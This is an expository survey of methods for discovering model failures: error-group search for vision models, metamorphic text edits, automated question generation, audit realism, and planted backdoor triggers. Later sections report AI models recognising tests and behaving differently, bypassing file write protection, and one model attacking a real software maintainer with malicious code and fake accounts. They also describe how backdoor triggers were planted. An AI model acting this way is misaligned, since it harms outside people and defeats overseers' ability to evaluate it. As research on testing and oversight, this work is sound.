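*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the writing and checking of descriptions for object detectors and for segmentation models, which outline objects. A detector can find a car but miss the bicycle beside it, and marking the whole photograph as wrong would hide which object caused the error. GH-ESD therefore evaluates each object or mistaken detection separately.

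A language model first writes hypotheses from a short description of the task, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". Further hypotheses come from captions of particular regions in the collection. For each hypothesis and each region, a vision-language model then answers whether the description fits, and the program turns its raw scores for "yes" and "no" into a matching score:

c = exp(z_yes) ÷ (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

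With raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", c is 0.88. If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as c rises. The program keeps the regions with c above 0.5, sorts them, and slides a window along the list. It fits a straight line of error against c in each window and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. In the paper's examples, the test accepted the hypothesis about dumpsters that look like trucks and rejected the one about very distant cars, for which errors showed no consistent trend.

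Taking the steepest of many lines again risks chance findings. The paper suggests a minimum of about five regions per window. If their scores are 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 and only the last is an error, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. Larger windows make such chance slopes less likely. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test. The overall result was almost the same and remained stable when they corrected for multiple testing.

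#### A benchmark of 42 groups

To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 public images. They collected the errors of four detectors and one segmentation model, and three computer-vision researchers defined 21 failure groups for each task. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the groups.

The main measure, Precision@10, is calculated for each expert group. It is the share of the ten regions ranked highest in a method's matching group that belong to the expert group. For example, if the expert group is bicycles partly hidden by a person and eight of the ten regions show one, the score is 0.8. On the detection groups, GH-ESD averaged 0.73 and HiBug2 averaged 0.63. With only the top five regions, their averages were nearly equal, at 0.78 and 0.77. On the segmentation groups, GH-ESD averaged 0.805, with no other method for comparison.

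Precision@10 does not penalise a method for reporting too many groups. GH-ESD needed 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations. When Gemini-2.5-Pro judged their meaning, 74% of the hypotheses matched an expert group, compared with 36% of the tag combinations. Gemini-2.5-Pro had also written the hypotheses, so its judgements may have been biased towards their style. Tags do have a disadvantage, though, because "bicycle" and "hidden" don't specify what is hiding the bicycle.

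Hypotheses written from the task description alone scored 0.62, those drawn from the images scored 0.21, and both together scored 0.73. Much of the method's success thus comes from a language model predicting where detectors will fail. That may work less well for failures that neither a language model nor three experts would predict. The benchmark cannot test this, because Zhang and colleagues replaced all predictions outside the expert groups with correct answers.

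### Properties that accompany the cause

Even when a group's high error rate is confirmed on thousands of new images, its description may be misleading. Jain and colleagues examined a classifier for effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Among patients without effusion, their method mostly flagged images taken from front to back. The paper's percentages imply that the classifier was wrong on about 18% of these images and 9% of those taken from back to front.

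When errors are more common on front-to-back X-rays, the direction of the X-ray may not be the cause. Back-to-front images are usually clearer, but the patient has to be well enough to stand. The errors could come from blur, from other signs of illness, or from the classifier using the position itself as evidence of disease. Better images would help if blur is the cause, but might do nothing otherwise. The collection can be used to separate these explanations only if it contains enough sharp front-to-back images or records how ill each patient was. Blurring a clear image would test the effect of blur directly, as long as the edit changed nothing else.

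Automatic captions can also mislead, because they describe what the images in a group have in common, whether or not it has anything to do with the errors. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, one of Domino's captions was the sensible "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", but the ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that fitted it. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing each cluster of hard images with the most similar cluster of easy ones. If both show streets with parked cars but only the hard cluster is dark, the comparison removes "parked cars" and keeps "at night". If the dark streets are also wet, it keeps both properties and does not show which one matters.

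PRIME's rule that every tag must matter is a similar safeguard, with the same limit. It shows that accuracy on black apes near a branch is lower when they are also hanging. But hanging apes may also be smaller in the picture or lit from behind, and the tags might not record that.

### Groups from the model's own concepts

In the methods so far, a separate model supplies the descriptions, which may be unrelated to how the model under test reached its answer. CB-SLICE, from Konforti and colleagues, avoids this by working with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then choose a label from those predictions alone. A tester can therefore overwrite one concept and see how the label changes.

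CB-SLICE starts from the images that the model misclassified. For each concept it calculates

T = (1 − p) · D(f₀, f) + p · D(f₁, f)

where p is the model's probability that the concept is present, and f is its set of probabilities for the labels. f₀ and f₁ are the label probabilities after the program sets the concept to absent or present, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The program keeps the concepts with the highest average T for each class. It then clusters the errors by the model's raw scores for those concepts, and favours clusters whose members share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. Finally, it overwrites concepts again to find those that most affect which cluster an image belongs to, and reports them as the explanation.

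Weighting by p can give a confident error a low score. If the model is 99% sure that a concept is present when it is absent, correcting the mistake counts for only 1% in the formula.

Konforti and colleagues compared methods on datasets with known failure groups. These are the Precision@10 scores for models that learned concepts and labels together:

| Dataset | Known failure groups | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
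|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum | Two 1s not coloured red, two 2s | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE had an advantage over the other methods because the researchers gave the models concept labels for the properties behind the known failures, which were the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Domino scored a perfect 1.00 on Waterbirds in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which used a different model and different validation images.

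The explanations are more informative than the scores because they show that errors on Waterbirds can involve a bird's predicted size as well as the background. A water background is the usual explanation for why classifiers mistake land birds for water birds, but it is not enough on its own, since the models here classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In one group of errors, the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds, as are all of those beside a lake.

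In other groups, the model predicted every listed concept correctly but still chose the wrong label. For instance, it recognised both 1s in a pair but got their sum wrong when they were not red. In the data, 90% of pairs of 1s were red, which suggests that these errors came from a shortage of examples in other colours.

Overwriting a concept is an intervention, so it gives causal evidence about how the model gets from concepts to a label, but it does not explain why the model predicted that the bird was medium-sized. The method also requires concept labels that cover the relevant properties, and a model that predicts concepts first and then uses them to predict the label. If a developer trains such a model to investigate an ordinary classifier, its failures may differ from the classifier's.

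### Conditions the collection lacks

A collection contains few examples of rare conditions and even fewer of their combinations. Suppose 5% of street photographs show rain, 10% were taken at night and 2% include a cyclist. If these conditions are independent, one photograph in 10,000 shows a cyclist on a rainy night, so a search that requires 30 images per group needs about 300,000 photographs to include this group.

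HiBug2 tries to predict such groups by replacing one tag in a known failure group with the most similar tag for the same attribute, or by asking a GPT model for likely failures. When it replaced tags, performance on the predicted groups was 7.6% below the overall level for bear classification and 64.6% below it for object detection. Confirming a prediction still requires images of the group. AdaVision can search the web for them, but Gao and colleagues warn that its retrieval gets worse as descriptions become more complex, and that web images may not suit specialised fields such as medicine.

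## Edits to text and questions for language models

A tester can present a language model with a rare situation just by writing it down, whereas testing an image classifier on a cyclist on a rainy night requires finding or generating the picture. Text is easy to edit, but it is hard to know what the correct answer is after the edit.

A pixel value can change by 1/255 without anyone noticing, but every edit to a text is visible because even the smallest one changes a whole character. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Adding "not" to "this medicine is safe in pregnancy" reverses the meaning, while rewriting a whole page can leave it unchanged. Text therefore has no equivalent of the norm bound on image edits, which let researchers reuse the original label without checking it. Many requests to language models, such as "review this paper", also have no single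 correct answer to reuse.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing can find errors without a known correct answer by comparing two outputs. The tester states a rule, called a metamorphic relation, for how an edit to the input should affect the output. Rewording a film review should not change the label a classifier gives it, and doubling every price in a shopping problem should double the total. If the outputs break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. However, a model passes if it makes the same mistake both times.

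CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, includes tests that edit the input in ways that should not change the prediction. In AdaTest, from 2022, a language model generates tests and a person chooses among them. AdaVision later applied this approach to images.

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, looked at whether it helps to edit the words that most influence the model. Their program works in three steps:

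1. It scores every word in the text. One way is to hide the word and measure how far the model's probability falls. If "positive" drops from 0.95 to 0.60 without the word "superb", that word scores 0.35.
2. A language model either weakens the top-scoring word, for example from "superb" to "good", or inserts a distracting word taken from texts that the classifier got wrong.
3. A filter rejects edits that seem to change the meaning or make the text much less fluent.

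The check on meaning uses a separate model that estimates whether one text entails another:

score = min( P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x) )

Here x is the original text and x′ is the edited text. The check must run in both directions because a review still entails a copy of itself with the second half deleted, although the shortened copy may give a different verdict.

The tests used small classifiers, with 66 to 500 million parameters, that sorted film reviews, news stories and software issue reports. Editing guided by word scores produced 2.30 times as many failures that passed a filter as simpler editing rules did. Many of the classifiers' failures came from relying too heavily on names or formatting.

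One of the paper's examples shows how hard the filtering is. The program changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and the pair gets an entailment score of 0.65. Most readers would no longer call that sentence positive, so a classifier that switches to "negative" is probably right. Chen and Besenk report that people usually agreed with the filter about the edits it accepted. A changed answer can also correct a mistake, since the models were wrong on 13–17% of the unedited issue reports.

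### Seven kinds of edit at five levels

A test that uses only one strength of edit cannot show whether a model fails gradually or suddenly. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, took 100 grade-school maths problems and edited each in seven ways, at up to five levels of strength. Six kinds of edit should leave the numerical answer unchanged. The other makes the question unanswerable, so the correct response is to refuse or point out the problem.

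A language model wrote 5,673 candidate edits, and 4,473 of them (79%) passed automatic checks, such as whether the original numbers were preserved and whether the added text was irrelevant. For most kinds of edit, the program assigned the level by measuring how much of the text had changed, regardless of the level requested. The checks relied on language models, and Golsefid leaves a comparison with human judgement to future work.

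A model's collapse point is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unedited problems:

| Kind of edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | None | None | None | None |
| Spelling errors and other noise | None | None | None | 2 |
| Layout and formatting | None | None | None | None |
| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | 1 | None |
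| Extra on-topic material | None | None | 3 | None |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable question | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The two stronger models withstood every edit to the wording, layout and surrounding text. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so ordinary rewording of problems this easy is unlikely to reveal much about current models.

The result for conflicting instructions is harder to interpret. These edits add an instruction, such as one to ignore part of the problem, and any answer other than the original counts as wrong. But a user who writes "ignore the discount" may mean it, and whether a model should obey depends on who gave the instruction.

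The five levels for unanswerable questions are different kinds of question, not increasing strengths of one edit. The models recognised missing information 92–95% of the time. Three of them recognised an impossible premise only 7–8% of the time, and otherwise usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi-4 mini, the weakest at arithmetic, recognised an impossible premise 47% of the time. It also had a lower threshold for collapse, 58% compared with 78% for o4-mini, because it solved only 72% of the original problems.

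### Planting a flaw in a research paper

Many outputs, such as a review of a research paper, cannot be marked right or wrong by comparing numbers. A tester can still plant a flaw in the paper and check whether the review becomes more critical. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) did this with 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing.

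Their program first extracts each paper's chain of reasoning, from results to conclusions to the main finding. It then breaks one link in the chain and edits the text to match, in one of three ways:

- It overstates a finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause.
- It adds a claim that no experiment supports. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and the edited version also claims a gain of 7%.
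- It weakens a result but leaves the conclusion as it was. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

The text of a review can change for many reasons, so the researchers also made harmless versions of each paper. These had American spelling changed to British, active sentences changed to passive, a few typing errors, or a different layout. Altogether there were 391 flawed versions and 540 harmless ones. The effect of a flaw is then

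effect = average change in the review after a flaw − average change after a harmless edit

Dycke and Gurevych measured changes in the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. Goyal and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to measure how much colour affected a classifier, but Dycke and Gurevych added harmless edits as a control.

None of the automatic reviewers responded significantly more to flaws than to harmless edits on any of the three measures. The reviewers included general models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, a system in which several models discuss the paper, and two models trained on reviews.

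The result could also have come from bad edits or an insensitive test. Three researchers inspected a sample of the edits and judged that 90% damaged the paper's soundness, although they often disagreed with one another about this. To check the test's sensitivity, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that paraphrases its original review, adds a comment about the planted flaw and lowers the score. The effect for this reviewer was clearly significant.

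The artificial reviewer makes the test look more sensitive than it is, though. Its effect was 1.70 times the standard deviation of its changes after harmless edits, compared with at most 0.13 for a real system. Its reviews of harmless versions were only paraphrases, so they would have varied less than a real system's. The real systems' reviews before and after a harmless edit shared only 27–57% of the points made in either. With this many versions, a simple comparison needs a difference of roughly 0.13 standard deviations to reach significance. The study therefore rules out a large average effect of flawed reasoning, but it could have missed a reviewer that caught a few of the flaws.

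An earlier study reported that GPT-4o mini found about 40% of errors in papers. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that a model could catch many of those errors, such as a wrong version of a well-known formula, by recalling facts, whereas catching the errors in their own study requires following an argument. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Searching for new questions

A program can also write new questions, as long as it can establish their answers. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions in an existing benchmark and divides a fixed budget between two searches. The broad search looks for topics it has not yet covered. The local search varies a question, for example by replacing a name, to see whether a failure recurs.

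Each search builds a tree in which every question leads to further questions based on it. To decide where to continue, the program gives each candidate question v, reached from question u, the score

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β · √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

- N(v) is the number of new questions the program has already generated by way of v, and N(u) is the same count for u.
- E(v) is how many of those questions the model got wrong.
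- β sets how strongly the search favours questions it has rarely followed up.

Suppose N(u) is 12 and β is 0.5. One candidate has led to six failures in ten attempts and scores 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. Another has led to one failure in two attempts and scores 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06. The program follows up the second, even though its failure rate so far is lower.

A language model then writes the next question, using web search and a Python interpreter to check the answer. A wrong reference answer would create a false failure, just as a changed label does in a generated image.

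Another language model describes each error, and the program groups the failures by clustering the questions together with these descriptions, much as Domino clusters images together with the model's answers. For failures at the edge of a cluster, the program finds the most similar question the model got right. It gives both questions to the language model that names the group, which discourages overly broad descriptions. Csurka and colleagues compared hard and easy images for a similar reason.

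Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 38% of the questions generated from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and Llama 3.1 8B failed on 86%. These percentages do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

#### A questioner trained by reinforcement learning

In Huang and colleagues' method, the model that writes the questions stays the same throughout. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* trains the questioner itself. It shows a small vision-language model a photograph, has it write several questions, and passes these to the model under test. A larger model, the verifier, judges whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct. The questioner's reward for a question is

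R = a · (d₁ + d₂) · V · (1 − C) − b · (1 − V)

- V is 1 if the question is grammatical, asks one thing, depends on the image and has a clear answer, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if the model under test answers correctly and 0 if it does not.
- d₁ is high if the question differs in meaning from earlier failures on the same photograph.
- d₂ is high if few earlier questions began with the same words.
- a and b set the sizes of the reward and the penalty.

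If a and b are both 1, a valid question that causes an error might score 0.3 for its new meaning and 0.2 for its unusual opening, for a total of 0.5. A valid question that the model answers correctly scores 0, and an invalid one scores −1. Without d₁ and d₂, the questioner could keep asking one kind of question that causes errors, such as how many people are in the picture.

In the main comparison, the trained questioner's questions covered 126 distinct skills, such as counting, compared with 109 for the best baseline, an untrained questioner. These are counts of the skills tested, not of separate failures. The model under test got 32% of the untrained questioner's valid questions wrong. Training a questioner on existing collections of hard questions raised the error rate to 37% but reduced the number of skills to 99, so a questioner that causes more errors does not necessarily find more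 kinds of error.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the final scoring, and its validity labels matched people's judgments on 80% of 2,000 questions. That is weaker support than it sounds, because Gemini labeled about 84% of the baselines' questions valid. If people accept a similar share, a program that labeled every question valid would match their judgments just as often.

### Scenarios that a model can recognise as tests

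Many of a language model's most important failures are actions it takes during a long task, such as deleting files without permission. A tester can look for them by inventing a situation and letting the model act in it. But current models can often tell that the situation is invented, and may behave better as a result. An unrealistic test may therefore not measure how the model behaves in real use, whereas for an image classifier, a lack of realism mainly makes a failure less relevant.

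Petri, an open-source tool that the AI developer Anthropic released in October 2025, automates these tests, which Anthropic calls audits. An auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools that the model under test calls. A judge model then scores the transcript.

#### Measuring realism

The simplest measure is how often the model states, in its answer or its reasoning, that it may be in a test. This misses cases where signs of a test affect the model's behaviour but its text never mentions them. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, instead show a judge model one audit transcript and one transcript from real use, and ask which is real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. It would be about 50% if the two were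 indistinguishable.

The measure depends on which real transcripts the tester chooses. Kissane and colleagues found that when their judge compared real conversations containing harmful requests with ordinary ones, it often mistook the harmful ones for tests. A scenario about a model resisting its own shutdown scored near 0%, even after the auditor received genuine software materials, because the unusual situation itself revealed that it was a test. Rewriting the scenario raised the score to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

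#### Improving realism

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates clues to the model that it is being tested into those that are part of the scenario, such as access to secret information, and avoidable ones, such as tool results that contradict each other. The new version has more detailed scenarios and a program that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced stated test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. This may not mean they were safer, because the opportunities now came later and were less obvious, and some models missed them.

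Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The model had to fix a program that could not pass its tests, and had instructions not to alter them. The audits became much more realistic, but the model's rate of cheating did not change significantly.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) spend more computation on each of the auditor's messages. The auditor drafts four versions of a message. A copy of the model under test criticises them, prompts two rounds of revision and picks the version most like real use. For coding tasks, they can also run the model under test inside the software that developers use it with.

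Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, begin with a real coding session, cut it at a natural point and let the auditor continue for up to three exchanges. The table gives realism win rates:

| Study | Change to the audit | Model under test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Real prompts, tools and codebases | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
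| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Criticism and revision | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Criticism and revision | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Criticism and revision | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Criticism and revision | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Lim and Neo | Continuing a real session | Three coding models | 29% | 42% |

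Rows from different studies are not comparable because the judges and the real transcripts differ. In the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, a copy of the model under test both selects the messages and judges the finished transcript, so some of the gain may reflect how that model rates realism.

The real sessions that Lim and Neo started from scored 43%, almost the same as their audits. But the judge also reads the real beginning of the session in each audit, so the audits' score is weaker evidence of whether the invented ending would pass as real on its own. Stated suspicion of being tested was rare, appearing in five of 900 audits and one of 100 real sessions.

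Greater realism can change which failures an audit finds. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' original audits, the auditor presented GPT-5.5 with documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to consult, and the model sometimes took drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. The revised audits dropped that combination, and the behaviour largely disappeared. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work more often than in the original audits. The revisions also made audits drift from their intended scenario. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computation for longer audits instead, they found more misbehaviour, but in less realistic transcripts. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also warns that what an auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives.

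Lim and Neo also used an edit that should change the model's behaviour. In one scenario, some models bypassed a file's write protection. When an edit to the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 still did it in some audits.

### Replaying a real incident with different facts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used the same kind of edit to investigate a failure that had already happened. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access turned on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating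 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, the model had described its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. One possible explanation was therefore that it lacked information. If so, adding the missing facts should stop the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this as follows:

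1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task, as it stood just before the malicious submission.
2. They added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing the tool results so that nothing reached the internet.
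4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

With about four added facts, the model more often than not answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every run with all 16 facts, so a lack of information cannot fully explain the attacks. When the researchers also added a section headed with an order not to attack, the model attacked in only three of 25 runs. Changes to the summary could therefore influence its actions, so a flaw in the method is unlikely to explain why the 16 facts did not.

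Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the model's invalid arguments always favoured the conclusion that let it continue. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but could not check this without access to the training data. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

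The team then built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. A model may attack more than it would in real use if its reasoning treats the targets as simulated, and less if its reasoning identifies a test of its conduct. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning in 89% of runs. Reasoning that identified a test appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs but was much more common in the newer Claude models, so their lower rates may not mean that they are safer.

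Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5's reasoning described the original incident that way, although its target was a real person.

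## Planted faults and user studies as tests of the search methods

A search that reports 50 failures may have found nearly all of a model's weaknesses or only a few of them. It is impossible to tell which, because nobody has a full list of those weaknesses. Counting reports also does not show which of two methods is better, since some reports are false and several may describe the same weakness. Chen and colleagues, who built HiBug2, could not find a standard way to evaluate methods that look for failure groups.

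Researchers have tested the search methods in two ways. Some plant a fault in a model and check whether a method leads people to it, which shows whether the method misses a known fault. Others ask people what they conclude about an unaltered model from a method's output, then test those conclusions on further images. This measures how often the method leads its users to believe something false.

### Twelve planted triggers

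Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet photographs. Each fault links a trigger, such as a fork, to an unrelated wrong label, such as "cicada". Security researchers call these faults trojans or backdoors. To plant them, Casper and colleagues trained the network for two more passes through a training set in which they had altered a few images:

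| Kind of trigger | Triggers | Change to the training set | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | Paste the picture into 1 image in 3,000 and change the label | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jelly beans, wood grain | Redraw 1 image in 3,000 in that texture and change the label | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | Change the label of about 1 image in 1,500, all of which already contain the object | 31–43% |

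Half of the patch and style triggers work on only one class. The green star, for example, makes the network call a wallet an orangutan, but the network learned during training to ignore the star on other objects. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a fixed test set would give little sign that anything was wrong.

Casper and colleagues first tried 16 attribution tools, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. They made the task easy by supplying 100 images that already contained a patch trigger, then measured how well each tool's map matched the patch's position. For comparison they used an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the model. On average, ten tools did no better than the edge detector and five did slightly better. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the answer changes,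 beat it consistently. A tester looking for an unknown fault would have a harder job, because they would probably have no image containing the trigger.

### Patches that look like something

Feature-synthesis methods do not need such images. They start from a label and build a picture that makes the model give that label. If a program optimises the pixels directly, the result is usually a texture that nobody can describe. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, optimise the internal values of an image generator instead, so that the patch is more likely to resemble an object. Their program looks for the change δ to those values that minimises

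average of L( f(A(x, δ, t, l)), target ) + R

- A draws the patch, distorts it at random (t), and pastes it at a random place (l) in a random photograph (x).
- L is small when the model f gives the target label.
- R penalises a patch that is noisy, looks artificial, resembles no class in particular, or resembles the target.

Because of the averaging, the patch has to work across many photographs and positions. The penalty for resembling the target is needed because a picture of a fly would make the model answer "fly" without revealing a fault.

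The patches that made a classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. To test whether the circles mattered, the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier had given "bee" a probability of 55%, but after the change it gave "fly" 97%. This is only one picture, but it shows how to test a description of a synthetic image, which is otherwise a guess.

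SNAFUE, one of two new methods in the 2023 study, automates the step from synthetic patch to real photograph:

1. It makes ten synthetic patches for the target label.
2. It runs these and 265,457 small natural images through the model, and records the model's internal values just before its output.
3. It picks the 300 natural images whose internal values are most similar to those of a synthetic patch, leaving out any for which the target is among the model's top ten labels.
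4. It pastes each one into 50 photographs and keeps the ten that most raise the probability of the target.

In step 3, the program gives less weight to internal values that vary more across the synthetic patches, relative to their mean. The weight is 1 minus the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, or zero if that is negative. A value with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of 0.75, while one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 is ignored.

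SNAFUE found that pasting a cat onto an envelope can make a classifier label the image "carton", and that black and white birds can produce the label "killer whale". The method works mainly between classes that the model already tends to confuse. For such pairs, 6.9% of the natural patches it chose produced the target label on at least half of the photographs, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from real pictures of the target. When Casper and colleagues tried to get items of clothing classified as vehicles, street signs and traffic lights, only one natural patch in 1,000 met that threshold.

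### What people recognised

To score the methods, the researchers showed people ten pictures per trigger and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. They surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each of the nine methods and 100 who saw the pictures from all of them together. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

Besides the methods above, the test included TABOR, which security researchers designed to reconstruct hidden triggers, and feature visualisation, which draws an image that strongly activates one part of the network. That part can be the output for the wrong label or a unit inside the network. The image can be built up from waves (Fourier) or by a small network that chooses each pixel's colour from its position (CPPN). The figures are the percentages of people who chose correctly, averaged over the four triggers of each kind:

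| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Visualisation, Fourier, inner units | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Visualisation, Fourier, output | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Visualisation, CPPN, inner units | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Visualisation, CPPN, output | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch (optimised pixels) | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
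| The same, with a retrained generator (new) | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE (new) | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Pictures from all nine methods | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and label, which may make planted faults easier to find than natural ones. But triggers with stronger links were not always easier to recognise. The style triggers worked 82–100% of the time and people hardly ever recognised them, whereas the natural features worked less than half the time and people recognised them most often. A generator trained on photographs of objects can draw something like an apple, but a patch can't easily show that a whole image has the texture of wood. The questions also differed, with words as the options for natural features and pictures for the other triggers.

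The methods were less predictable than their averages suggest. For the fork, 98% of people chose correctly with the original robust feature-level adversaries, but only 1% did with the version that retrains the generator. Guessing would give about 12%, so the second version's pictures must have led people towards a wrong answer. Seeing more pictures did not always help. With one visualisation method, 97% of people identified the smiley emoji, but only 70% did when they saw the output of every method.

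The researchers also gave the test to CLIP instead of people, but its results would not have identified the method that worked best for people. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was highest, at 21%, for the Fourier visualisations of the output, with which people had done no better than guessing. It was only 6% for the robust feature-level adversaries, the best single method for people.

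The test was easier than real debugging in two ways. It specified which wrong label the methods should aim for, out of ImageNet's 1,000. It also gave people a list of eight possible triggers, though an open competition removed that list.

### Four secret triggers

The network also contained four natural-feature triggers that the researchers had kept secret. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) invited other teams to find them and report the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, each entrant had one guess per trigger. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked only 18–40% of the time.

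Two of the five entries named all four, and two named three. The fifth, which used SNAFUE, found only the spoon and offered "white dog" for the chair. RFLA-Gen2, one of the two best entries, improves on the retrained generator and also beat the 49% record on the original 12 triggers. The other, *TextCAVs* (2024), generates no images. It translates CLIP's vector for any word the user chooses into the model's internal values, then measures how much a small move in that direction would raise the score for the wrong label.

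Naming a trigger without a list is much better evidence than choosing it from eight options. But both of these methods can compare the faulty network with a clean one to separate the planted link from everything else the network has learned, and a developer whose model picked up a fault in ordinary training has no clean copy. The competition also did not solve the style triggers, which people still could not reliably identify.

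### Testing what people conclude

Johnson and colleagues studied natural errors, rather than planted ones, in a ResNet-18 that lists the objects in everyday photographs. They counted an error when the model missed an object that was there. For each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four groups of images from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, a similar method that clusters the model's internal values along with its confidence. They added four groups of randomly chosen errors per object, which made 60 groups in all.

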